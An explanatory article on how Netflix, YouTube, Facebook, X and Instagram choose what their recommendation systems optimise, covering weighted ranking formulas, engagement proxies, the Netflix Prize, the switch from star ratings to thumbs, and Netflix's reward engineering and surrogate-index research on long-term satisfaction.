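# How Netflix, YouTube and Facebook changed what their recommendations aim for

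## What a recommendation system is told to maximise

A recommendation system is software that selects and ranks films, videos or posts for a particular person. Netflix's home page, YouTube's suggestions and the Facebook feed all depend on one. A platform cannot observe how much someone values what they see, so its system predicts something the platform can record, such as a click or minutes watched, and ranks items by that prediction.

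Several companies have changed what their recommendation systems predict. In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, the minutes users spend watching, and it later added answers to survey questions. Netflix replaced star ratings with viewing data and a thumbs button. In 2018, Facebook gave extra weight to comments, reshares and reactions between people. Some short-video feeds now train on users' answers to in-app questions about clips they have just seen.

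### How a feed gets its order

A platform holds far more items than it can examine each time someone opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. Meta (2023) described this process for Explore, the page where Instagram users go to find something new. The first step collects thousands of candidates, including posts similar to those the user has liked or saved. A small, fast model cuts these to about a hundred. A larger model then separately estimates how likely the user is to click on each remaining post, like it, or ask to see less of its kind. The models learn to make these estimates from records of what people did with earlier posts, and Meta can retrain them every hour on new records.

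The estimates alone do not give an order. One post may have a better chance of a click and another a better chance of a like, and somebody has to decide how many clicks a like is worth. Meta settles this with a weighted sum:

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less) + …

Each P is an estimated probability, and each w is a weight that Meta's engineers can adjust. The system sorts posts by score and then applies a few final rules, such as not showing two posts by the same author in a row.

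Most large platforms use something similar. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a ranking system as typically a sum of this type, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The paper draws on a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms. X (formerly Twitter) lists fifteen predicted actions in the notes to the ranking code it released in May 2026, ranging from liking and replying to blocking or reporting the author. The hostile actions carry negative weights. For Facebook's short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists ten predictions, seven of them about watching, such as how long the user will watch, whether they will reach the end and whether they will go on to another clip.

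An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Its formula has three terms: a click, watching to the end, and a request to see less.

| | Stunt clip | Bicycle-repair lesson |
|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| P(watch to the end) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| P(see less) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Score with weights 1, 1 and −2 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Score with weights 1, 4 and −2 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

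The stunt clip ranks first under the first set of weights and the lesson ranks first under the second, although the videos, the viewer and the predictions are the same in both rows. The order flips once the weight on finishing passes about 1.7. Keeping that weight at 1 and raising the penalty for "see less" above about 5.3 would also flip it, but the two changes would affect other videos differently. A heavy weight on finishing raises the rank of videos short enough to finish easily, while a heavy penalty for "see less" lowers the rank of videos that some viewers dislike.

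Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the order of posts. A large weight on a rare action can add more to a post's score than a small weight on a common one. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed Business Insider's reading of the weights that X published in August 2026: about 20 for copying a post's link to share it, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. On those figures, a 1% chance that a reader copies the link adds 0.2 to a post's score, the same as a 40% chance of a like.

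Such figures soon go out of date. Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023, and it had already changed the published weights once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* appeared soon afterwards. Mick, a user who goes through each newer release with the help of an AI model, gives five successive values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* for X's penalty on a predicted "not interested", rising from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 late that year.

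Engineers can check a predicted probability against what users went on to do, and improve the model when the prediction is wrong, but no record of behaviour contains the correct weight for a like. Someone has to choose that weight, either by judgement or by testing which value improves another measure the company cares about.

Weights also affect what people make. Within days of X's August release, the trade press was using the weights to advise people on what to post. Mick interprets a later release as including a rule that removes reply points from posts that solicit replies, though he could not confirm that X had turned it on.

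### Three things a company can change

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous because a company can choose separately what to record, what its formula adds up, and how to judge the result.

A signal is anything the platform records that may show what a user values. The signals available depend on the buttons and questions designers put on the screen. Users of Explore can press "Not Interested" on a post, or use "Tune Your Algorithm", a feature described in Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, to name kinds of content they want more or less of. Without such controls, an irritated user can do little more than scroll past. Defaults also matter. In a 2021 internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

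Explicit feedback is a judgement a user deliberately gives, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or down, or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the platform infers a preference, such as clicking, watching or skipping. Engagement, the industry's usual term, covers the actions a platform counts while people use it, including both implicit feedback such as viewing time and explicit feedback such as likes. A public like is also a message to other people, and a user may give one to please a friend.

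The ranking objective is the quantity that the system predicts and sorts by, which in practice means the terms of the formula and their weights. A company can change it without adding any buttons for users. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces an August 2026 post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry. An angry reply raised the score as much as a friendly one. X had therefore boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, which pushes strangers' posts down by comparison. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen a lot. Engadget's writer replied that his own feed suggested otherwise, and neither impression is a measurement.

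The success metric is the quantity the company uses to decide whether to launch a change. Platforms usually measure it with an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users the changed version and compare them with everyone else. One common success metric is retention, which is whether users come back, or keep paying, after a stated period.

These choices can be made separately, but they affect one another. Meta's engineers can use an optimisation program to search for good weights. They specify which weights it may vary, a goal metric, and limits on how far other metrics may fall. Meta reports that the search sometimes takes more than a month. If managers replace the goal metric, the next search may produce different weights even though nobody has rewritten the formula. But a new survey question does not change the feed until someone gives its answers a weight.

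When Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs, it first changed the button that viewers press. The points Facebook gave to comments, reshares and likes in 2018 were weights in a formula. When people say that YouTube "maximised" watch time, they may mean that YouTube used watch time in its formula, to decide whether to launch a change, or both.

### What each signal costs

Every quantity in these formulas is a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for something the company cannot measure directly or soon enough to use. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* gives an unusually clear example, a prediction of how likely a person is to "enjoy this post". Meta does not observe enjoyment itself, and the signals behind the prediction include liking, commenting, resharing and the time spent on the post.

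Clicks are the easiest proxy to collect. Almost every visit produces some, and they arrive immediately, so they suit a model that retrains hourly. But people click before watching, so they are judging the title and the picture. Watch time arrives a little later and covers more of the experience, but a viewer can sit through something out of curiosity or irritation. Both measures overrepresent heavy users, because a small share of people accounts for most of the activity.

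Ranking by predicted engagement does help companies keep people using their platforms. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram ran experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over about three months. Platforms at the group's workshop also reported lower retention in similar private experiments. The normal feeds use many terms besides engagement, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement predictions. Still, the results explain why a company would hesitate to drop them.

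Survey answers come closer to a judgement of the item, but they are scarce. In a satisfaction survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users a short question about an item they have just seen, which reduces the tilt towards heavy users. To use the answers in ranking, the platform has to train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically correlate with real answers at about 0.2. They therefore account for about 4% of the variation between answers, which makes them a weak guide to one person's opinion of a video. The wording of the question also affects the answers. "Is this worth your time?" sets a low bar, and several workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

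Retention is closest to what a business wants and the hardest to work with. It is slow to measure because nobody can know today whether a user will still be around in six months. It is also noisy, because each user is recorded only as having stayed or left, and most changes to a feed change the total very little. Suppose that 90% of users return within a month and a new formula lifts this to 90.1%. A test needs roughly 1.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing many combinations of weights multiplies the number of users needed.

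Using existing data is easier, though it has a different flaw. People who comment a lot may come back more often, but they might have come back whatever the feed showed them. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for estimating the weights that would maximise long-term retention.

Companies therefore tend to decide what to launch using tests of one or two weeks, and some check the accumulated changes against a holdback, a group that goes without the new features for six to twelve months. A change that increases activity in a short test can reduce it in the long run. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

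### Three readings of lasting satisfaction

Companies that change their signals often say that they want lasting satisfaction, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the user comes back, or that the user approves of the item when asked about it afterwards. In the most demanding sense, it means that the user, on reflection, endorses how they spent the time as a whole.

A man who watches comedy clips in bed for an hour every night is an ideal user by retention, because he returns daily. He may also say truthfully that each clip was funny, yet say on Sunday that he would rather have slept than spent seven hours watching. Better questions about individual clips would not reveal this regret, because he objects to the total time rather than to any one clip. Researchers have since built formal models of this conflict between impulse and considered preference.

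Retention can also understate a video's value, since someone who learns to repair a bicycle from one excellent video may have no reason to return. Engagement can be high even when approval is low. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

A study of 715 American users of X compared engagement-based ranking with users' stated values, which are closer to their considered preferences. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) recounts how Ziv Epstein and his co-authors gave participants a standard questionnaire on 19 personal values. They then scored posts from both the feed of accounts each person had chosen to follow and the "For You" feed that X's system selects, according to how well they matched that person's answers. Posts that clashed with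 a user's stated values were more likely to get into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to explain much of this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X*, but X weighted them heavily, and people often replied to posts that angered them.

The data come from September and October 2024, well before X changed how it treats replies. The researchers observed feeds without altering them, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one weight. A list of people's values also does not show whether they think their time was well spent. Someone who values tolerance may consider an evening of arguing with bigots worthwhile, and would then endorse a feed that this method scores as misaligned.

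## Netflix replaces star ratings with viewing data and thumbs

Netflix began by renting DVDs by mail. Members queued films on its website and could rate each one from one to five stars. Cinematch, the company's recommendation software, used those ratings to predict how many stars each member would give other films. Netflix knew which discs members ordered, but a returned disc didn't show whether the member had watched it. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), an account from inside the company, explains that a star rating was the main evidence that a member had watched a film. Netflix therefore made the predicted rating its ranking objective.

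### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make these predictions 10% more accurate. Under the rules that Netflix (2006) published, contestants received training data, which came to about 100 million past ratings, and a further set of films and members for which they had to predict the ratings. Netflix scored the predictions by root mean squared error, or RMSE:

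RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)² )

Here n is the number of ratings, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them. An invented example with three films shows the steps.

| | Predicted stars | Actual stars | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Film B | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Film C | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squared errors add up to 2.5. Dividing by three gives 0.83, and the square root of that is 0.91. The average error is smaller, at 0.67 stars, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. The error on Film C is three times the error on Film A, so it adds nine times as much to the total.

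Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody would have scored about 1.05. Netflix was asking for an improvement over Cinematch roughly as large as Cinematch's improvement over that crude method.

Teams could submit predictions once a day. Netflix posted each team's score on one part of the withheld ratings and kept the score on the other part secret, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account. The secret score decided the prize, so a team couldn't win by tuning its system to the public leaderboard.

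A year into the contest, a team called Korbell had improved on Cinematch by 8.43%, using a combination of 107 algorithms and more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix examined the two strongest algorithms. One was matrix factorisation, which gives every film a short list of numbers and every member a list of the same length. To predict a rating, it multiplies the lists entry by entry, sums the results, and adds the total to an average rating. If a film's numbers are 0.9 and −0.2 and a member's are 1.0 and 0.5, the total is 0.8, which raises an average of 3.6 stars to a prediction of 4.4. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the ratings people gave. The other algorithm was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together.

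In the two-part post *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars*, Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) reported that a blend of just these two algorithms reduced the error to 0.88, an improvement of about 7.6%, or three quarters of what Netflix had asked for. Netflix's engineers had to rework both algorithms before putting them into service, because the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion by 2012, with more arriving all the time.

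The rest of the 10% improvement took two more years and hundreds of predictive models. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team of former rivals, won in September 2009 with an improvement of 10.06%. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that another team had submitted an equally good entry 20 minutes too late. It also repeated Netflix's claim that the improvement doubled customer satisfaction with recommendations. The winning entry reduced RMSE by about 0.1 stars. The contest did not measure satisfaction, so its results cannot support Netflix's claim.

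Netflix never adopted the full winning system. Amatriain and Basilico wrote that when Netflix tested some of the new methods on past data, the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort, and that the company's interest had by then moved beyond predicting ratings. Netflix did keep some of the contest's algorithms, so the popular story that it threw its million-dollar algorithm away is only half right. The two algorithms from the contest's first year were still running in 2012, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

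Amatriain and Basilico called RMSE a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. RMSE counts an error on a film that Netflix would never recommend as heavily as an error on a film at the top of the page. For example, correcting a prediction from 1.9 stars to 1.2 improves the score without changing any sensible recommendation. The contest also used only films that members had chosen to rate. Even with a perfect score, Netflix would not have known which film a member wanted to watch that night.

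### What streaming let Netflix see

Netflix launched its streaming service in 2007, while the contest was still running. Amatriain and Basilico wrote that DVD members chose carefully and well ahead because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Streaming members wanted something to watch immediately. They could try several titles and abandon them, and Netflix could see whether they had watched all of a video or only part of it.

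By 2015, according to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, Netflix was also recording the member's device, the time of day, the day of the week, where on the screen the member had found the title, and which recommendations the member had seen but not played. Amatriain, in *Big & Personal*, adds browsing and searches. This data was far more plentiful than ratings. In the last quarter of 2011, members streamed 2 billion hours, or about 22 million hours a day, and gave about 4 million ratings a day.

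Netflix uses this behaviour to guess what someone wants to watch, for example in the "Continue Watching" row. A member who leaves a film half-watched may mean to finish it tonight or may have been bored by it. Netflix's algorithm estimates which is more likely from how long ago she stopped, where in the film she stopped, whether she has watched other things since, and which devices she used. Netflix could not have got any of this information from a DVD queue. Someone who stopped near the beginning and has since watched three other films has probably given up on the first one.

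Netflix also changed its ranking objective. Amatriain and Basilico wrote that it now gave the highest scores to titles that a member was "most likely to play and enjoy". Suppose a member would probably give a documentary 4.8 stars and a comedy 3.4, but has a 2% chance of starting the documentary this evening and a 15% chance of starting the comedy. A system that sorts by predicted stars puts the documentary first, but one that also considers the chance of a play may well put the comedy first.

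Netflix continued to use ratings alongside other data. Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations* described a Netflix graph in which ratings and the team's other improvements together beat a baseline ranking by more than 200%. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that their main ranking algorithm worked better with a "pretty healthy dose" of plain popularity.

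Netflix judged new algorithms by behaviour as well. Its A/B tests, which typically ran for two to six months, compared how many hours members streamed and how many cancelled. One test compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People tended to think one list was better because its titles looked more relevant and it included the original British series, but the other list, which gave more weight to popularity, did better in the test.

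Gomez-Uribe and Hunt justified these metrics by Netflix's business model. Members paid a monthly fee and could cancel at any time, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt considered increasing revenue nearly the same as increasing the value members got. Retention changed too little to settle most tests, and they relied on viewing time partly because it rose and fell with retention. But they also reported that more tests raised total viewing without a detectable effect on retention than raised both. Some of those tests may have been too small to detect a gain in retention, and in others people may have watched more without becoming more likely to stay.

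Counting hours has another flaw, acknowledged in the same paper. A film lasts about two hours, while a series might run to 60 hour-long episodes, so the measure gives series far too much weight. Counting the number of different titles a member discovers may give too much weight to films.

Viewing data also partly reflects Netflix's own choices about what to show. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours members streamed. Behavioral Scientist's *How Netflix's Choice Engine Drives Its Business* notes that people watch films at the top left of the opening screen more often than films elsewhere. This is partly because Netflix puts its best guesses there and partly because those films are convenient to pick. If Netflix treats every play as a sign of taste, a title can keep a good position partly because it already had one. The 80% figure doesn't separate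 good prediction from convenience, because it measures what people watched with recommendations in place, not what they would have found without them.

### Thumbs and percent match

By 2013, Netflix's engineers were saying publicly that they trusted viewing behaviour more than star ratings. Gomez-Uribe told Wired, in an interview that Gizmodo quoted, that people rate *Schindler's List* highly but may not want it "on a Wednesday night after a long day at work". The interview also described many ratings as "aspirational". Members said they often watched foreign films and documentaries, but Netflix's records showed that they seldom did.

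Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, announced at a press briefing in March 2017 that Netflix would drop star ratings. Variety reported his main observation that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watch the silly films more often. The Verge's *Netflix is ditching five-star ratings in favor of a thumbs-up* quoted his example of a member who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler comedy, but watches the comedy "10 times more frequently". Yellin posed this as a rhetorical question, and the figure of ten is not a measurement.

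Netflix also complained that many members misunderstood the stars. The rating shown beside a film was a personal prediction, but they took it for an average of everyone's ratings, as on a shopping site, and rated films as if reviewing them for strangers. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, the post that accompanied the change in April 2017, said people understood at once that thumbs were for teaching the system their own tastes.

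Netflix had tested thumbs in 2016. According to The Verge, it gave them to hundreds of thousands of new members around the world, left other members with stars, and compared the number of ratings after a few months. Testing on new members was sensible because, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had explained, existing members often react to the change itself, while new members have no older version to compare it with.

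Accounts of the result conflict:

| Source | Effect of thumbs on the number of ratings | Star ratings collected |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's own post, 2017 | 200% increase | not given |
| Yellin, as reported by Variety, 2017 | 200% more | over 10 billion |
| Gibson Biddle, a former Netflix product manager, looking back | twice as many | 5 billion |

An increase of 200% means three times as many ratings, so Biddle's figure is a third lower. Moore, in *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings*, took both of Biddle's numbers from a later blog post. Netflix's statement deserves more weight because the company ran the test and published the figure at the time. Biddle's total is also doubtful because an earlier post by Netflix's engineers said the company had more than 5 billion ratings in April 2012 and was adding 4 million a day. At that rate it would have collected another 7 billion by spring 2017,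 which fits Yellin's figure much better.

The size of the test is also uncertain. Liedtke (2017) wrote in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* that Netflix had run tests on millions of subscribers over the previous year. There may have been several rounds of tests, with Yellin describing only one.

Members now saw a "% Match" instead of predicted stars. A 98% match was Netflix's estimate of how well a title suited that particular member, not the share of viewers who had liked it. Netflix based the score on viewing habits and past ratings, including the old stars. It hid scores below 50%, according to Variety, or below 55%, according to Quartz's *Netflix doesn't care whether you think the film is good*. Quartz added that a missing score could mean either that the member would probably dislike the title or that Netflix had too little data to tell.

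Some subscribers suspected that Netflix's real motive was to protect its own productions, because hostile users had recently flooded a comedy special by Amy Schumer with one-star ratings. Moore rejects this explanation, and the 2016 test predates the episode. But members did lose ratings they had treated as a guide to quality. Netflix also removed written reviews in the summer of 2018, according to *Netflix Is Removing All of Its Online Reviews in August* (Reisinger, 2018), which noted that few members had ever used them.

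### What three times as many ratings can show

The test showed that people press thumbs more readily than stars. It is less clear whether Netflix learned more from them, since each thumb carries less detail. In information theory, a choice among five equally likely answers carries about 2.3 bits, and a choice between two carries 1 bit. Three thumbs can carry at most 3 bits, slightly more than one star rating, while two can carry at most 2, slightly less. On this rough measure, whether thumbs could beat stars at all depends on whether Netflix's figure or Biddle's is right.

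Those are upper limits, and real ratings carry less information. If four in five thumbs point up, each carries only about 0.7 bits. The value of the extra ratings also depends on who gave them. Netflix would learn much more from the first thumb of someone who had never rated anything than from another by an enthusiast with a thousand ratings, but its total does not separate the two.

Thumbs also don't mean quite the same thing as stars. Netflix told members that they could give a thumbs-down to a title they weren't interested in watching, and that this would remove it from their home page. Some of the new ratings may therefore have been requests to hide films people had never seen, which are useful for arranging a home page but aren't judgements of the films. A thumbs-up, unlike a star rating, didn't distinguish films people enjoyed from films they loved. Netflix partly restored that distinction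 in 2022 by adding a double thumbs-up, as Frankel reported in *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation Game*.

Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, told Quartz that thumbs matched what people played more closely than stars did, and took members out of a "critics mindset". The closer match is an improvement for a company trying to predict plays, but it can't show that thumbs are a better record of what people value, because the comparison uses plays as the standard. If a woman plays comedies but most admires documentaries, ratings that match her plays more closely are a worse record of what she admires.

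Comparing the recommendations that each kind of rating produced would have given better evidence. Netflix could have asked members some weeks later whether they were glad they had watched what it suggested, or reported whether the group given thumbs cancelled less often. Its announcement included neither result. The Outline objected at the time that using behaviour did not guarantee better recommendations.

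### Why people watch films they rate lower

Yellin's example of documentaries and silly films is the strongest part of Netflix's case, but it has several possible explanations. One is that members used stars to record admiration. A member who believes she is reviewing *Schindler's List* for other people will judge how good it is, and her five stars accurately answer that question, though it isn't the one Netflix wanted answered. If this explanation is right, the fault lay in the wording and the display, and a clearer question might have fixed it without giving behaviour priority.

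Members' ratings also contradicted their viewing less than it seems. According to Liedtke, the five stars officially meant "hated", "didn't like", "liked", "really liked" and "loved". A member who gave a silly film three stars had therefore told Netflix that she liked it, and watching several more such films doesn't show that she misreported her tastes.

What people watched may instead have reflected their mood and what was convenient. A tired person picks something light, and a comedy is easier to fit into an evening than a three-hour drama. People also barely pay attention to some of what they play. One reader commenting under Variety's article described playing "fluff tv in the background on repeat" but watching something good once, with full attention, so the background programme would look like the favourite in Netflix's data.

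Other readers blamed the catalogue, which is a plausible explanation. Suppose Netflix offers 20 documentaries that a member would give five stars and 200 comedies that she would give three. If she is equally willing to play any of them, she will watch ten comedies for every documentary because Netflix has licensed more comedies, not because she prefers them. She might also have already seen the best documentaries and have little interest in rewatching them.

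Netflix had the data to test this explanation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the take-rate, the share of recommendations that lead to a play. Comparing the take-rates of five-star documentaries and three-star comedies shown in the same positions would remove most of the effect of the catalogue having more of one kind than the other. Yellin compared only how often people watched each kind. A higher take-rate for comedies still wouldn't show whether people valued them more or just found them easier to start.

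Netflix's practical argument holds up against much of this criticism. Its own research found that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing. If the home page were full of admired films that members didn't feel like starting, they would go elsewhere, and they would get nothing that evening from the films they didn't play. A system that recommends what to watch on a weeknight therefore has good reason to consider what people play on weeknights.

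That is a reason to use viewing data, but watching a lot of something is not the same as valuing it. A member might watch thirty forgettable comedies in a year and one documentary that she recommends to all her friends and remembers for a decade. She might name the documentary as her reason for keeping her subscription, but if Netflix measured value by viewing hours, it would attribute nearly all of it to the comedies. Netflix's help page blurs this difference by listing "how long you enjoyed a Netflix title" among the signals the company uses, although it can only record how long the title played.

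The Variety reader with the background television predicted that a service full of "frequently watched mediocrity" would not keep many subscribers. Netflix had 94 million when it dropped the stars, and a later Quartz article put its audience at 325 million, so the prediction looks wrong. But the growth does not show that Netflix was right to rely on viewing data. Netflix was also planning to spend about $6 billion on original programming in 2017 alone, and subscribers may have come more for the programmes than for the order in which Netflix listed them.

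## Netflix looks for early signs of long-term satisfaction

Netflix treats retention as its main test of value because members can cancel at any time. A renewal costs the member money, unlike a click, and reflects a whole month of viewing. In *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction*, Joshi, Kohli and colleagues (2024) say they aim to help people find entertainment they truly love "so that they keep coming back to the service".

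### Why renewals teach a ranking system so little

*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) called retention the company's "north star" but concluded that optimising for it alone was impractical, so Netflix doesn't train its recommendation system only on whether members renew.

One difficulty with learning from renewals is that nearly all members renew each month. EMARKETER, citing Broadband TV News, put streaming cancellations at 5.5% a month in 2024, up from 2% in 2019. At the 2024 rate, about 94 or 95 of every 100 subscribers renew, and most of them would probably have renewed with somewhat better or worse recommendations. By the measure used earlier for thumbs, learning whether a member renewed gives Netflix about 0.3 bits of information, compared with about 0.7 for a single thumb rating. A member can also rate several titles in an evening.

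Cancellations also come late, and they aren't tied to any particular title. If a member tries three disappointing series in March and cancels in May, Netflix cannot tell which series put her off, or whether any of them did. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at Google, where researchers wanted to optimise for people returning to a platform. Return visits were too sparse, and too weakly connected to any single recommendation, to be a good training signal.

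Prices and programmes affect membership too. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) mentions price changes in the United States, Mexico and Spain, a cheap first month in Japan, and new tests of free trials. Six of the ten biggest sign-up days of the previous five years came from live events. If someone joins for a boxing match and leaves a month later, a system trained on cancellations would count the cancellation against whatever it had recommended in between.

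### A reward built from plays, finishes and thumbs

Netflix trains instead on what members do with a recommended title. Pan and colleagues treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, in which the context is a member's visit and the system chooses what to show. The member then skips, plays, finishes or rates a title, and a formula called a reward function turns that response into a number. The system learns from past records to choose titles that earn a high reward, so the reward function determines what it aims for.

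The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the recommended title and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues consider this a strong baseline, but warn that pushing it too far promotes clickbait. They propose a proxy reward that considers more of what the member does:

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

They don't specify the function f. Suppose it gives 1 point for a play, 2 for finishing the series, 1 more for finishing within a week, 2 for a thumbs-up and −4 for a thumbs-down. Here is how this invented formula would score three members who start the same eight-hour series.

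| What the member does | Hours watched | Reward for plays alone | Invented proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in two days, gives no thumb | 8 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Finishes in five weeks, gives a thumbs-down | 8 | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| Stops after 15 minutes, gives no thumb | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

All three members score the same if the reward counts plays, and the first two score the same if it counts hours. The disappointed finisher spent eight hours on something she disliked, so the invented formula gives her the lowest score, below the member who gave up.

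The bonus for finishing quickly is harder to justify. Someone may finish a series in two days because she loved it, was ill in bed, or found a cliffhanger at the end of every episode. Each term in the formula is a guess about what a behaviour means, so Netflix needs a way to check it. Pan and colleagues call their procedure for this reward engineering. They hypothesise that a behaviour indicates satisfaction, add it to the reward, train a new version of the system on that reward, and compare the new version with the old one in an A/B test.

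### Why Netflix added a second thumbs-up

Five years after dropping star ratings, Netflix added a double thumbs-up for titles members love. In *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, Netflix explained that when people love something, they tell their friends about it and want more of it. Frankel reported that members had also complained in surveys that one thumb wasn't enough.

The new button affects recommendations more strongly than the old one. For example, according to BGR's *Netflix adds Two Thumbs Up button for better recommendations*, a member who gives two thumbs up to *Bridgerton*, a period romance, might then see more series from the same production company and more titles with the same actors.

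Netflix kept the simple buttons that had brought in more ratings instead of going back to five grades, and divided only the positive answer. This makes sense if most ratings are thumbs-up. Suppose again that four in five are, and that a quarter of those become double thumbs-up. The average rating then carries about 1.4 bits of information instead of 0.7. Splitting the thumbs-down would be less useful, since a single one already removes a title from the member's home page.

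Netflix also had a commercial reason, according to Amanda Lotz, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology. She told ScreenHub that knowing what subscribers love helps Netflix give priority to titles likely to keep them paying, at a time when many people were cancelling streaming services. Netflix later made a similar connection in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), writing that members who fall in love with a title return more often, which helps retention.

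Like heavy commenters on social media, these members might have come back anyway. Netflix's data scientists have worked on separating cause from correlation. *Learnings from scaling Causal ML at Netflix* (Alexandre, 2024) lists estimating the value of actions such as "thumbing" among the company's uses for causal methods.

### Feedback that arrives weeks later

When a reward counts whether members finish a series and whether they give it a thumbs up or down, some of that feedback takes weeks to arrive and some never does. A member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and finish it a month later, and many members finish without rating it. If Netflix waited for complete records, its system would be working from old data and would be particularly bad at recommending new releases.

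Pan and colleagues' solution is to predict the missing feedback. For each past recommendation, a separate model uses what the member has done so far to estimate what she will do later. Netflix then calculates the reward from the observed and predicted feedback, and updates the recommendation system without waiting for the rest of the feedback to arrive.

Using the invented formula above, suppose a member watches two episodes on the first night. The model gives her a 60% chance of finishing the series and a 30% chance of finishing it within a week. It also predicts a 15% chance of a thumbs-up and a 5% chance of a thumbs-down. Her provisional reward is

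1 + (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.15) − (4 × 0.05) = 2.6

Ten days later she has watched nothing more. The reward can no longer include the bonus for finishing within a week, and the model now predicts a 20% chance that she will finish and a 5% chance that she will give a thumbs-up. With the chance of a thumbs-down unchanged, the reward falls to 1.3, and the next round of training uses this lower figure.

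Pan and colleagues concede that a system using these predictions still relies on observed feedback, but they find it easier to reason about a simple reward for a thumbs-up than about a complicated function of early viewing patterns. They add that predictions can help correct for biases in who gives feedback. However, if people who rarely rate dislike a series for different reasons from people who rate often, a model trained on the frequent raters may wrongly predict how the infrequent raters would respond.

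### Can two weeks stand in for two months?

A system can get better at earning its reward without making members happier. Pan and colleagues often found that a model that improved on past data had flat or even negative results in an A/B test. They take this as a sign that the reward doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction, and they adjust the reward until the better model also does well in the test. But if Netflix tries 40 rewards that make no real difference, about one will look like a significant improvement by luck at the usual 5% level, so a successful reward needs a second test.

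The A/B test therefore has to predict long-term effects well, yet companies want short tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether two weeks of data would have led Netflix to the same decisions as two months. The 200 tests of personalisation algorithms contained 1,098 test arms, or groups of members who received a changed version.

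For every arm, they measured the average daily value of an outcome over 63 days and compared it with the average for members who had the normal version. They then tried to forecast the 63-day result from the first 14 days:

predicted 63-day average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the member's value on the first day, Y₂ on the second, and so on. The model learns the weights b from earlier data on the same members or from a similar test. Researchers call such a forecast a surrogate index. Zhang and colleagues forecast a measure from its own early values, but they didn't name the measure.

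The forecast and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched that many of them.

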